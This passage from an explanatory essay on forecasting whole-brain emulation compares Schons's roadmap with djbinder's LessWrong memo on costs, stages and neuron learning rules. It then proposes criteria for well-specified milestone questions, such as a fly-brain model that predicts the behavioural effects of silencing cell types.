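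The chain also depends on a large fall in cost. Schons's simple extrapolation from the mouse puts a first human connectome at about $100 billion, but he allows only tens of billions for the whole emulation. In his account, the small animals help reduce the cost by showing which data matter, so a fly emulation built by measuring everything would not support that part of the chain.

The LessWrong memo gives a similar date, the mid-2040s at the earliest, if there is no AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can). This is weak confirmation, because djbinder takes the date largely from Schons. The memo does add a different account of what happens if AGI comes first. Software could then take over proofreading and much of the design of experiments, and the remaining delay would be physical:

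| Stage | Time in djbinder's account |
|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and checking at least one mouse | 2–4 months |
| Scanning the human brain | 2–4 months |

The stages mostly have to happen in order and together take 7 to 20 months, though djbinder puts the most optimistic total at roughly six months and thinks more than a year is more likely.

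Here, unlike in Schons's roadmap, the mouse serves as a rehearsal, which is needed because scanning destroys the brain. A team that finished a human scan and then found it had failed to label an important molecule could not scan that brain again. A mouse success would be the last check before an attempt on a person, and forecasters would learn little from it until the other stages were nearly done. The worm, fish and fly are hardly needed except to find out how detailed each model neuron must be.

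The memo's most useful argument is that the milestones do not test learning. Nearly every existing model has frozen connections, so it can behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but cannot learn. In djbinder's view the hard part is the "update rules" by which neurons change over hours and days, and nobody has tried to determine the complete rules for even one type of neuron. The memo estimates that this would take between a million measurements, at about $100 million, and a hundred million, at $5–10 billion. If that is right, a fly emulation with frozen connections would give almost no evidence about the most important step, even if it passed every behavioural test, and forecasters should save the larger revision for the first model that learns as its animal does.

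The memo's numbers warrant some caution. Its author says the ideas are their own, but the AI model Claude helped write the memo and produced most of the appendices, where many of the estimates come from. The estimate of 7 to 20 months also assumes that the rules can be learned from experiments on a few batches of cultured neurons, each of which takes one to three months to mature.

### Writing a better milestone question

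A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute said that there is no scientific consensus on what would count as a good enough emulation. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* hoped that the paper would prompt work on more rigorous standards for such models. Until those standards exist, people who write forecasting questions have to set their own.

A forecasting question about emulation should name the animal and say whether the model must copy one individual. Participants in one prediction market on uploading had been arguing over whether it was science fiction when one of them noticed that the question, as worded, would resolve "yes" if a worm were trained, scanned and simulated.

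A milestone should also state which parts of the model must come from the animal's wiring and which may be trained to imitate the animal. Without that rule, Eon's walking controllers would count towards a fly emulation. If the milestone is a percentage of behaviours, it should list them, because 90% of a worm's behaviours is a different target if the list includes egg-laying and learning than if it covers only crawling and turning. No model should have to match a worm more closely than another worm of the same strain does, but it should score higher than a model that always gives the same answer or a rewired copy of the network.

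A forecasting question should also define publication. A question about a connectome should specify how much proofreading is required, or judges could disagree about whether a draft like the zebrafish map counts. The judges should be able to run the code, and the question should name them or specify how they will be chosen.

One question that would meet these conditions is whether, by the end of 2034, a team will publish a working model of one adult fly's brain and nerve cord that correctly predicts, for at least 80 of 100 cell types, whether silencing that type changes the fly's behaviour. An outside laboratory would run the experiments after the team froze the model, and would pick 50 types that change behaviour and 50 that do not, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50. A copy of the model with rewired connections would also have to score below 60.

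A separate question should cover learning, using Kaufman's two groups of trained animals, because a model could pass the test above even if its connections never changed. The question writer should also ask for a running record of the attempt's funding and staffing, because how much forecasters can learn from a miss depends heavily on both.

Finally, forecasters should estimate two more probabilities at the same time, that of a human emulation by some fixed date if the milestone question resolves "yes" and that of one by the same date if it resolves "no". If their answers are 15% and 14%, the milestone is not a leading indicator of a human emulation, though it may still matter to fly biologists.
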